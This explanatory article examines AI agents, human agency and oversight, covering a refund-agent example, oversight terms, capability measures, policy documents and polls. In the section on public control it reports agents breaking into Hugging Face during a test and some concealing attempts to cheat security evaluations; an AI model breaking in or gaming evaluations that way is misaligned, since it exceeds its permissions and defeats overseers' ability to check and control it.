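# Human Oversight of AI Agents and the Appeal to Human Agency

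## What are AI agents, and what do "human agency" and "human oversight" mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools to take actions, such as running code, sending email, filling in web forms or making payments. Companies and the press also use the term "agentic AI", sometimes for one agent and sometimes for several that work together. AI agents became ordinary consumer and office products during 2025 and 2026, accompanied by debate about whether people keep the power to choose, and to act on their choices, when software acts for them, and about what it would take to supervise that software properly. The debate centers on the terms agency, autonomy, oversight and control, which people often use as if more of one always meant more of the others.

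EU law does not define an AI agent. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission's explainer on the EU's main AI law, reports broad agreement that, at a minimum, an agent processes input from its environment and on that basis carries out actions that may affect that environment. A light switch with a motion sensor comes close to meeting this minimum. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions. A system has more agency the better it can represent its surroundings and its own options, hold goals, attach expected values to possible actions, select among them, plan and monitor a sequence of steps, and learn from results that differ from what it expected. The seventh dimension is autonomy, the capacity to do all this more or less without outside control. The light switch scores almost nothing, a robot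 vacuum cleaner scores a little, and today's AI agents score much higher. The agents' scores are uneven across the dimensions, since people still mostly set the end goal while the agent works out the sub-goals and the plan.

An AI agent can act on a request as well as answer it. In Chai and Railton's example, someone asks an agent to find and buy a cinema ticket for a given evening. The agent checks what is showing, looks up reviews, considers the films the person has liked before, and buys the ticket. A chatbot given the same request could recommend a film, but the person would still have to buy the ticket. Both can use the same language model. They differ in the software around the model, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls a scaffold (METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do). The scaffold gives the model tools and runs the loop in which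 it uses them.

### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. The agent can read incoming messages, look up orders, email customers and pay refunds. The shop has given it the standing goal of settling complaints in line with the returns policy, and has assigned a clerk to supervise it.

A customer writes that a lamp arrived with a cracked shade. The model first drafts a plan: find the order, check whether the policy covers the damage, reply, and pay a refund if one is due. The model by itself produces only text, so to look up the order it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the order tool and gives the order number. The scaffold checks the request against the agent's permissions, runs the lookup and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. The result shows that the lamp cost €45 and arrived six days ago, and that the shop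 has refunded nothing on the order. If the record had shown an earlier refund for the same lamp, the agent might have asked the customer about it or passed the case to the clerk. A programmer writes every branch of an ordinary automated script in advance, whereas the agent's model works out the next step as the results come in. The cycle repeats until the complaint is settled, the agent's permissions block the next step or a person steps in.

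The tools determine what the agent can attempt, and the permissions determine which attempts go through. The agent's main actions differ a good deal in what a mistake would cost:

- **Reading an order** changes nothing in the shop's records, though it does expose a customer's name and address to the agent.
- **Sending an email** is harder to undo. The shop can send a correction, but it cannot make the customer unread a promise.
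- **Paying a refund** moves money. If the payment was wrong, the shop has to ask for it back and may not get it.

A cautious shop would therefore let the agent read orders freely but require the clerk's approval for refunds, with limits on email somewhere in between. Companies that sell agents to consumers set similar limits. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, has separate permissions for read and write access, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026). OpenAI's rival product, Dots, can request refunds on a customer's behalf. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices a price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

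### Agency, autonomy, oversight and control

Human agency is a person's capacity to form aims, choose among real options and act on the choice with effect. Any of these can fail without the others. A person may know what she wants but have no real alternative, or may choose freely but find that the choice changes nothing. The definition includes forming aims because, as Chai and Railton point out, people revise their end goals as well as the steps towards them. The terms can be confusing because "human agency" belongs to people, while an "agent", in most writing on the subject, is a piece of software.

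An agent's autonomy is how much it does without a person directing or approving it. Human oversight is the set of arrangements by which people monitor the system, intervene in it, reverse what it did or stop it. Control is about whether those arrangements work, that is, how far what the agent does depends in fact on the informed judgment of the people in charge. (Theories of "meaningful human control" add conditions about reasons and about who answers for the result.)

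Chai and Railton write that autonomy reduces human control or oversight. This is plausible as a tendency, and their driverless car, which must swerve before anyone could consult a human, is a good example. But autonomy does not reduce control or oversight by definition, and small changes to the refund agent are enough to vary one without the other.

Suppose the clerk at first opens every complaint, starts the agent by hand, and approves every email and refund. The shop then lets the agent start by itself whenever a complaint comes in. The agent now has more autonomy, but the clerk still approves every email and refund and can refuse them on the same grounds as before, and the customers have the same options.

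Next the shop adds a complete log of the agent's tool calls and a one-day hold on payments, during which anyone on the staff can cancel them. This increases oversight without changing how much the agent does unprompted. It gives the shop more control only if somebody reads the log and uses the hold.

Control can also weaken even when the formal arrangements stay the same. For example, a new clerk who has never learned the returns policy might take over approving an agent's refunds. The agent still sends the same requests and the clerk can still refuse them, but the clerk can't tell which refunds are due and so approves them all, including those the previous clerk would have caught.

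The customer's agency can change even if the agent and its supervision stay the same. If the shop closes its telephone line, a customer whose problem fits none of the usual categories can no longer explain it to a person and can only write an email for the agent to process. She has lost an option, perhaps the only one that would have worked. The shop's owner saves a salary and can spend the money on something else, so the same step may well increase the owner's agency. A claim that agents increase or reduce "human agency" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose agency is affected.

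### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Three common phrases describe a person's role in overseeing an agent. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. For example, a clerk is in the loop if the agent must send an approval prompt, a request for permission to take one action, before each refund. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The clerk might watch a list of refunds as the agent pays them and halt the agent when something looks odd. Some of the money will already be gone by then, so this arrangement suits actions that are slow or easy to reverse better than it suits payments.

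In policy writing, "human in command" commonly means that a person decides whether to use the agent at all, for which purposes and with which permissions, and can withdraw it. That person need not review each action, so the shop's owner can be in command without ever looking at a refund.

Terms for human oversight are not used consistently. At a London conference in September 2026, covered by Mondaq, Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey used "human in command" to mean that the agent takes no binding action without human sign-off, which many others call "in the loop". Shah used "in the loop" for a person who works on the decision alongside the agent and can redirect it midway. So a company's assurance that its agent has a human in the loop means little unless we know which actions need approval and who can stop the others.

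One product can also combine all of these, applying different ones to different actions. The user of a dot approves every purchase, and is to that extent in the loop. The dot watches apartment listings or subscription prices without asking each time. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* describes a new activity view that lets the user see and stop these tasks, which puts the user on the loop. The user also chooses which email account or calendar to connect, and can delete the dot. Schemes that grade whole agents by level of autonomy have to reduce this mixture to a single rating.

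Shah expected that over the following six to twelve months, most agents in live use would have a person either approving consequential actions or taking part in the decision. Within two to three years, more of the repeatable work would move to on-the-loop supervision. This is one consultant's forecast, but it gives some idea of where businesses think they are heading.

### What agents can do at the end of 2026

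The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and times them. It then runs an agent on the same tasks, several times each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is one half. In March 2025 it was about an hour for the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used new and harder tasks with checkable answers and estimated it at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026. They found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

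The 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long an agent works alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks behind METR's published horizons come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figure does not cover work in general. The tasks are also self-contained, and the human in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. The 50% success rate is an average, and results vary widely between tasks. When METR tested GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of roughly that length, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

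METR's choice of a 50% success rate makes its horizon less useful to anyone supervising an agent. A shop would not let software pay refunds if it got only half of them right. The shop would want something like 99%, but METR does not report a horizon at that level because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

The exact lengths are also less certain than they look, and less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For the November figure, that would mean a range of about 12 to 62 hours.

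Agents do worse on tasks that can't be checked automatically. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, double the 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models. OpenAI's tasks are not directly comparable with METR's, but a success rate just under one half at two to four hours is much lower than a 27-hour horizon would suggest. Some of that gap is probably because real tasks have a history and half-stated requirements, while test tasks are tidier.

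Agents have reached people who are not programmers. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada started using Muse in the weeks after its September launch, according to Mark Zuckerberg in Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, and they use it most often for shopping. About a quarter of users use it daily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta's Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. OpenAI introduced Dots the same month for its more expensive plans and opened them to the $20-a-month plan on December 2. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying customers. This indicates how many people Dots could soon reach, but it doesn't measure how many have set one up.

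A dot watches the accounts its user has connected and raises matters without being prompted, so it starts work that a chatbot would not. OpenAI and Meta both require approval before the actions that matter most. Meta requires it before Muse publishes, sends or spends, according to Mint's *OpenAI Dots vs Meta Muse*. The overseer in these cases is the user, who has had no training for the task and probably took on the agent to have less to attend to.

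## How did public debate come to set agentic AI against human agency?

Psychologists wrote about "agentic" people decades before companies wrote about agentic software, and they disagreed about what the word meant. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Many continued to the highest setting. Milgram attributed this to an "agentic state", in which people who accept an authority come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible for the result. He contrasted this state with autonomy, so in his sense people became more agentic by giving up control of their own actions.

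Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, used "agentic" to mean nearly the reverse. Behaviorists such as B. F. Skinner had treated behavior as a product of the environment. The Association for Psychological Science's *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency* gives Bandura's reply that the influence runs both ways, because people also deliberately regulate their behavior and change their circumstances. An agentic person in this sense forms intentions, thinks ahead, keeps to her plans, and reflects on whether they were good.

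Bandura also used the term "proxy agency" for getting what one wants by having others act on one's behalf. A client who hires a lawyer, for example, gets the use of skills she lacks and saves herself trouble, but she now depends on the lawyer's competence and goodwill.

The software industry's use of "agentic" overlaps with both psychologists' uses. An AI agent carries out other people's wishes, like Milgram's obedient volunteers, yet engineers call it more agentic the more it plans and decides by itself, which is closer to Bandura's meaning.

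"Human agency" was an official phrase in European policy well before AI agents were ordinary products. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which has seven requirements, beginning with "human agency and oversight". Under agency, the group wanted people to know enough about an AI system to make informed decisions about it and challenge it, and to be protected from serious decisions that a machine makes alone. Under oversight, it described the in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command arrangements. These provisions suit a system that decides something about a person, for instance by scoring her loan application. They are a less obvious fit for an agent that acts for her at her request, since she may have handed over some control on purpose.

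### How companies made agents the theme of 2025

Google announced a "new agentic era" in December 2024, when it released its Gemini 2.0 model. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, chief executive Sundar Pichai described agentic models as ones that can think several steps ahead and "take action on your behalf, with your supervision". The prototypes in the same announcement mostly kept the user in charge. Project Mariner, which operated a web browser, could type, scroll and click only in the tab the user had open, and it asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as a purchase. Google acknowledged that Mariner was slow and not always accurate. Jules, a coding agent, worked under a developer's direction.

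In January 2025, two technology executives described AI agents as workers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his blog post *Reflections* that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. In the next sentence he apparently treated them as tools, repeating the company's belief that putting "great tools in the hands of people" leads to good and widely shared results. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told the CES technology show that month that "AI agents are the new digital workforce" and predicted an industry worth trillions of dollars (Fortune, 2025).

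OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, predicted more everyday uses. He said that in 2025 ChatGPT would go from being very smart to doing things in the real world for its users, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. The news site Axios shortened this to "2025 is the year of AI agents". Both remarks appear in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, which computer scientist Cal Newport wrote exactly a year after Altman's post. As Newport's title suggests, the forecast seemed to have failed by January 2026. Weil's part of it now seems early more than wrong, given how quickly people took up Meta's Muse in the fall of 2026.

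The phrase "on your behalf" appeals to anyone who would like an assistant, while "digital workforce" appeals to employers, and employees can reasonably hear it as a threat. In the shop with the refund agent, the owner and the clerk would take Huang's sentence differently.

### The UN's report on choice

On May 6, 2025, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) published its *Human Development Report 2025*, which was about AI and titled *A matter of choice*. UNDP's framework comes from the economist Amartya Sen, for whom development means expanding people's freedom, including both the options they have and their power to use them in pursuit of their own values. UNDP accordingly defines human agency as the ability to hold values, set goals and make commitments, whether or not these advance the person's wellbeing. Under this definition, a person whom software steers to a better outcome has not necessarily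 gained agency.

UNDP uses a separate word for machines, "agenticity", meaning the degree to which an AI agent can carry out tasks on its own initiative over extended periods. Having two words makes it possible to ask how agenticity affects human agency without assuming that they are the same kind of thing.

UNDP is worried because people now delegate some of their choices to machines, as well as tasks. Earlier machines carried out tasks using decisions their builders had built in, whereas developers now train AI systems by letting them make decisions and giving feedback on the results. UNDP argues that such a system can observe what a person does but not why, so it can automate her choices without reliably reflecting her goals and needs. It may also start choosing differently after she has come to trust it, without any sign that it has changed.

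UNDP proposes judging whether to delegate a decision by whether doing so expands or contracts people's agency and freedom. Few people want to study raw weather data, and a forecast helps them decide when to plant crops or whether to carry an umbrella. At the other extreme is a machine that decides whether someone is a combatant or a civilian. People have very little freedom left if they can't know which actions, such as carrying a backpack or leaving home at night, will change how the machine classifies them. UNDP places other systems between these cases, with driver assistance on the side that enhances agency and AI job interviews on the side that degrades it. It argues that, in general, simple tools promote agency more easily, while highly agentic systems can do more good or more harm.

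UNDP's recommendations to policymakers are fairly remote from the supervision of agents. They fall into three areas of action:

- **A "complementarity economy"** would use fiscal measures and talks between employers and workers to favor AI that augments people's work.
- **Innovation "with intent"** would steer research toward social goals, partly through new benchmarks that measure what AI contributes to human development.
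- **Investment in capabilities** would use AI to tailor education and extend health care, so that more people can benefit from it.

A signed essay in the same volume calls talk of AI agents "grossly misleading", arguing that algorithms want nothing and are only sophisticated tools. The volume's chapter on agents, by contrast, says AI agents should be viewed as agents and not as tools.

### A coalition against replacement

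The American reply was blunter, and its supporters were a much odder mix. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) was endorsed by Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security advisor; Ralph Nader; the broadcaster Glenn Beck; the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio; the economist Daron Acemoğlu; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; a teachers' union; and several religious organizations. The Future of Life Institute's edition (2026) dates the text to January 26–28 in New Orleans. Chase Hardin (2026), who works for the institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, announced the declaration on March 4 in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* as the principles of a growing "pro-human movement". The press noticed the coalition's breadth, as in Dawn's headline *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

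The preamble describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decision-making roles. The signatories prefer controllable tools that amplify what people can do. They set out 33 principles under five headings.

One of those headings, "Human Agency and Liberty", contains few rules on delegation. It covers a ban on legal personhood for AI, individual liberty, personal data, the privacy of mental and emotional states, and a requirement that systems "empower, rather than enfeeble" their users. The principles that bear most directly on agents are under "Keeping Humans in Charge". According to these principles, people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions. They should also have both the authority and the capacity to understand, guide, forbid and override AI systems, which is a stronger demand than a right to switch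 them off. Operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly, and developers must not design systems that resist shutdown or replicate themselves. The signatories want an independent review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system if it is not obvious that people could control it.

They also use "agency" in a collective sense, arguing that AI development must not irreversibly limit "our agency over our future" and that big changes to work and civic life need democratic support. A society could lose agency in this sense even if every member was happy with a personal assistant.

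The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration but said that some provisions, including those on liability, would need more work before they could become policy.

None of the 33 principles mentions AI agents or "agentic AI" by name; journalists made that connection. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) presented the principles as a response to agentic AI that was beginning to manage complex tasks and military logistics, and it renamed the section on keeping humans in charge "Humanity-in-the-loop". As a result, some readers saw the declaration presented as opposing agents, although it is about AI in general, and especially about replacement and superintelligence.

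### From personal choice to public control

By September 2026, people debating AI agents had a specific incident to argue about. Agents had broken into the online platform Hugging Face between May and July, during a test OpenAI had started. The UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the breach the subject of its first thematic brief. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period the panel examined. Some agents concealed attempts to cheat on security evaluations. The panel's experts concluded that the episode gives no assurance that people can reliably control agents, particularly as the agents get better at finding loopholes.

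On the day the brief came out, 22 countries adopted a declaration on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly, in an effort led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. They declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control" and indicated that an independent supervisory body is needed. These governments were concerned with whether anybody could stop the software, while UNDP had focused on what happens to a person's choices when software makes some of them.

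Two groups that advise the European Commission took up both concerns in a joint statement on November 16, 2026. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors subtitled it "Governing for safety, security and human agency". In its abstract, which opens the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the advisers argue that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". They still want the EU to keep its existing laws, including the AI Act, at full strength and enforce them despite external pressure to weaken them.

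The advisers would let lower-risk applications move faster, but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. Presumably, an agent that drafts replies to refund requests could move faster than one that runs part of a power grid. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that build them, and to have a safety system that learns from incidents, near misses, monitoring and independent evaluations.

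The abstract lists human agency last among the things to safeguard, after security, fundamental rights and democratic accountability, and does not define it. *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (DG Humana, 2026) asks whose agency the advisers mean. The abstract supports more than one answer. Fundamental rights belong to individuals, but the advisers also worry about dependence on "non-European actors" and want more technological sovereignty, which is closer to a concern for Europe's power to act as a bloc. Europe could become less dependent on foreign suppliers without giving a customer of the lamp shop any more choice about how to complain.

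### Threat, extension and virtue

These critics treat agency as something that AI can take from people, whether one decision at a time or from a whole society at once. The companies argue that agents extend it. An agent that books the hotel or claims the price difference on a television does things for its user that she had no time or patience to do herself. This is Bandura's proxy agency with software as the proxy, and by promising supervision the companies address the worry about depending on someone else.

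People in technology also use "agency" to name a virtue. In start-ups, they praise someone as "high agency" if she finds a way around obstacles and doesn't wait for permission. In February 2025 Altman published *Three Observations*, which BGR (2025) summed up as an incredibly optimistic view of what advanced AI and agents will mean. Altman expected agency, willfulness and determination to become extremely valuable, and AI to give individuals more impact than ever. The same month, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted that agency matters more than intelligence.

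On this view, people differ in how much agency they have, and a capable AI agent multiplies the agency a person already has. The declaration's signatories focus more on companies and governments, which can protect or erode people's agency through design, law and market power. The positions share one assumption, that initiative is a personal capacity people can lose. A rule against enfeebling users depends on that assumption, and an admirer of high agency would hardly dispute it.

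Companies and critics agree on more than their slogans suggest. Google promised user supervision from the start, and the declaration's preamble endorses tools that empower people. The two sides differ much more over who decides when a system is safe enough. Altman wrote in *Reflections* that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually, so that society can adapt and the company can learn from experience. The declaration's signatories want outsiders to review the riskiest systems before development begins. The Commission's advisers are in between, since they would let lower-risk applications go ahead more quickly.

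### What people tell pollsters

The Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely US voters online on February 19–20, 2026, between the writing of the declaration and its launch. According to its *New Poll* (2026), when respondents chose between one pair of statements, 77% preferred that AI stay under human control, with people deciding what to delegate and able to stop systems when needed, while 11% preferred to give AI more independence for speed and scale. When respondents rated individual principles, 83% agreed that human operators must be able to shut powerful AI systems down promptly, and 77% wanted independent review of highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them.

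The campaign's headline figure is that Americans chose human control over speed "by 8 to 1". This comes from a different pair of statements, which split 80% to 10%. The winning statement combined human control with protection for children and relationships, strong privacy rights, limits on concentrated power and corporate accountability. The other described fast progress without heavy rules, with safety coming mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and with markets deciding what works. Someone who cared only about children's safety had a good reason to pick the winning statement, so the 8 to 1 result doesn't isolate support for human control. The 77% to 11% result is better evidence of that support, although its wording presents control as a safeguard without mentioning that it might be slower or less convenient.

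The institute had a stake in the answers and helped promote the principles it was testing. The margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, wider than the roughly 3.1 points for a simple random sample of this size, probably because of the weighting. Neither the institute's stake nor the margin of error comes close to explaining a 66-point gap. The preference also crossed party lines, with 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Donald Trump's choosing the broad "pro-human" statement.

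In its survey of 21 countries, UNDP asked people what they expected rather than what they wanted. Respondents rated, on a 10-point scale, how much "freedom of choice and control" they felt they had over how their lives turn out. They then rated how much they expected to have in five years, as digital technologies, including AI, became more integrated into daily life. UNDP counted answers of 8 to 10 as a high sense of control and grouped the countries by its Human Development Index, which combines income, education and health.

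| Countries by human development | High control now | High control expected in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | 44.6% | 45.8% |
| High | 56.5% | 57.5% |
| Very high | 45.4% | 32.1% |

The expected loss appears only in the most developed countries, where it is about 13 points. Younger respondents were also more pessimistic than older ones. UNDP says the causes are unclear and suggests people in richer countries may have had more exposure to AI. The question covers all digital technology, so some of the pessimism may be about phones and social media.

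Neither the control question in the American poll nor UNDP's question mentions AI agents. A person can want AI to stay under human control and still be glad to have an agent do her shopping, particularly if, like Muse, it asks before spending her money.

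## Does giving an agent more autonomy take agency away from people?

Much of the worry about AI agents treats agency as something people give up each time software takes over a decision. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. AI agents decide things that people used to decide.
2. Deciding things is what a person's agency consists in.
3. So the more autonomy agents have, the less agency people have.

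Lists of AI risks include a similar concern. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, includes the delegation of key decisions to AI in its definition of "loss of human agency and autonomy". It quotes IBM's AI ethics board, which warns that agents could affect people's ability to think critically, "make choices and act independently".

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, gives a stronger version. As AI gets smarter, people outsource more of their decisions to it, until deciding for themselves would only give them worse results. They can then either assert their agency and do worse, or submit. People in this scenario are still free to pick their own careers and mortgages and live with the consequences. This counts as a loss of agency only if making a decision oneself matters apart from how it turns out, or if an option that always turns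 out worse is no longer a real option.

### Do agents decide what people used to decide?

Giving an agent more autonomy often takes decisions away from people. If a shop clerk used to judge each complaint and a refund agent now judges most of them, those decisions have moved from a person to software. But agents also make some decisions that nobody made before. A user whose agent notices that her television has dropped in price and starts a claim would probably never have checked the price herself, so she has not lost a decision.

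The premise fits AI agents better than earlier software. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents interpret vague instructions in ordinary language, which gives them more discretion over how to carry out a task. Suppose the owner tells the refund agent to be generous with loyal customers. A programmer writing an ordinary script would have had to ask the owner whether a customer with two orders in five years counts as loyal. The agent will decide this itself, and the owner may never learn that the question came up.

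An agent can do more of the work without making more of the decisions. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how much the AI should lead, and who should have authority over consequential decisions. For example, someone might want an agent to do nearly all the work of finding a flat but still want to choose the flat themselves.

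### Is agency the same as deciding?

Agency, as defined at the start, includes forming aims and acting with effect as well as deciding. A shop owner who stays up until midnight reading every complaint makes more decisions than one who delegates them, but she may have no time left to consider opening a second shop. Her attention is limited, so she may have to give up some decisions to make others. The argument that an agent's autonomy takes agency away from people depends on the tacit assumption that the number of decisions is fixed, so that every decision an agent makes leaves one fewer for people.

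The premise is still partly right. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* also found that people valued taking part in some activities for the experience, as well as for practical reasons such as trust or money. Few people value filling in refund forms for the experience, but someone who enjoys planning holidays loses that enjoyment when an agent does the planning for her, even if the plan is excellent.

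Accepting an AI's judgment can be harmless too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, holds that deference disempowers people only when it has certain effects, such as leaving them with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not authentically their own. A traveler might defer to her agent by booking the hotel it recommends. But if the agent wrongly told her that the hotel she wanted was full, she has lost a choice without knowing it.

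### The delegation reply and its limits

Hiring someone does not usually make an employer less of an agent. Bandura counted acting through others, which he called proxy agency, as a form of human agency, alongside acting alone and acting together with others. A shop owner who speaks no French can sell lamps in Lyon by hiring a clerk who does. The refund agent might likewise let her issue refunds at three in the morning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the similar point that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority.

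This is a good reply to the claim that delegation by itself reduces people's agency. But it holds only if the employer can set the aim, check the result and take the task back, and with AI agents any of these can fail.

The owner may not have set the agent's aim. Suppose the company that sells the refund agent has tuned it to keep payouts low, because shops that pay out less tend to renew their contracts. The owner wanted customers to come back and meant to delegate only the work, but she has also let the seller choose the aim.

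Checking can also become a formality. DG Humana gives the example of a housing clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants. She may change any placement, but she has forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds each, and she can't see what the ranking left out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes the danger that a person keeps "nominal authority" over decisions but has no moral connection to the result.

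Taking a task back from an agent is often harder than handing it over. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI agents, warns that organizations under pressure to be productive keep delegating more, so it says teams should be able to give work back to a person easily and without stigma. If the shop has let its clerk go and nobody else knows the returns policy, the owner can switch off the agent but can't easily go back to handling refunds by hand.

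People who delegate work may not need to keep the skill to do it themselves. Korkman and St. Gray (2026), in *AI Shifting the Dynamics of Agency*, report on discussions among researchers who study customers for companies. The participants thought it unreasonable to expect people to know how to do everything themselves. They drew a comparison with the right to repair a product, which can give its owner agency even if she couldn't do the repair herself. For AI, this might mean a right to go back and overturn a decision. The comparison seems sound as long as someone is available to do the repair. If the shop owner can't judge a complaint about wiring, she needs to be able to find someone who can.

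An AI agent also differs from an employee in how accountability affects it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that accountability steadies a human delegate's behavior before anything goes wrong, because people know their actions can affect their own future. When an AI agent makes a mistake, the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. An owner can rely to some extent on her clerk's wish to keep the job, but she has no such assurance with an agent, so she has more reason to check its work.

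The delegation reply therefore shows that an agent's autonomy can increase a person's agency, and we can expect this when people meet the conditions. We would need to measure how often they do.

### Is agency something one can have more or less of?

The argument that more autonomy for AI agents means less agency for people treats agency as a quantity that passes from one to the other. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, deny that agency comes in amounts. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that people attribute agency to one another in social relations, and that it is inseparable from accountability. To treat someone as an agent is partly to expect her to answer for what she does. On this view, the same system can be an agent to one person and not to another, and it makes no sense to say that AI models have "increasing agency".

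Part of their evidence comes from how AI researchers have used the word. They took six definitions of an agent from the mid-1990s and compared them with a scheme from linguistic anthropology that has two parts:

- **Flexibility** means controlling one's behavior, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react.
- **Accountability** means being open to praise and blame, and having rights and duties to act in certain ways.

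All six definitions included control and design. Only one, by the researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, included anticipation or accountability, and its form of accountability was an expectation that agents return favors.

Timaite and Castelle also cite research on languages such as Samoan, whose grammar can give clues about whether a speaker sees someone as an agent. In an experiment they describe, some people who used a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not.

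The language research and the chatbot experiment are good evidence that people attribute agency and differ in how they do it. They don't show that agency exists only in the attribution, since people can also disagree about whether soup is hot even though it has a real temperature. The comparison of definitions shows that most of these researchers left accountability out, but this is a mistake only if accountability belongs in the definition, which is the point in dispute. Timaite and Castelle also chose the six definitions as exemplary cases, so they are not a representative sample.

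Timaite and Castelle suggest asking users whether they would blame an agent, consider it answerable, or exchange gifts with it. Because such questions still sounded absurd, they predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent". People have since adopted agents by the million, presumably without viewing them in these ways. An account of agency based on accountability was therefore a poor guide to whether people would use this software, though it may still help us decide how to treat it.

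The main reply to Timaite and Castelle is that we can measure much of what people allow an agent to do. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a user called Alice permits her agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. If Alice doubles the limit, the agent has more autonomy in a measurable sense. She could also record how many hours it runs before anyone checks its work. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) proposes that software teams write down what an agent may do and how closely people oversee it, so that others can review and test those terms.

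Timaite and Castelle could accept most of this. They observe that existing scales of AI autonomy describe how much control a person exercises, and a permission is also a relation between a person and a system. Chai and Railton's seven dimensions don't add up to a single amount of agency either.

It is hard to tell whether giving an agent more autonomy takes agency away from people, because the two have no common unit. Alice raised her agent's limit from $50,000 to $100,000, but we can't tell from those figures whether she lost or gained agency. We would also need to know whether the agent trades in line with her aims, whether she can follow what it does, and whether she could stop it.

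### A simulation without people

Monasterio Astobiza (2025) studied this question with a computer simulation in *Do AI agents trump human agency?*. The agents were simple rule-following programs of four types: cooperators, defectors, free riders that exploit the efforts of others, and "super-reciprocators" that amplify cooperation. The simulation ran for 157,097 iterations under varying conditions, including crowding and the supply of resources. Sparse populations formed a strong consensus, while crowded ones fragmented. Cooperation lasted only when resources were above a certain threshold. "Alignment", a measure of how far the agents' behavior converged, stayed between 0.28 and 0.37 throughout.

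In a blog post about the work, *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, Monasterio Astobiza draws the much larger conclusion that the space for human agency begins to shrink as artificial agents get better at alignment and optimization. The simulation can't support this, because it had no people in it. The post relies on an analogy. The simulated agents gave up their individual strategies under high stress, so real AI systems might leave less room for human judgment when they optimize for some measure of success. The post's real-world example is hiring software that filters candidates by set efficiency criteria and so sidelines other ways of judging them. That may well happen, but the evidence for it would have to come from studies of hiring. The paper's abstract also warns against seeing "sophisticated decision-making" in what the programs did.

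### Whose agency?

Korkman and St. Gray meant their discussions to be about customers' agency, but the participants kept returning to their own because they worried about executives who wanted to cut jobs. As with the shop's telephone line, a change can help one group while harming another.

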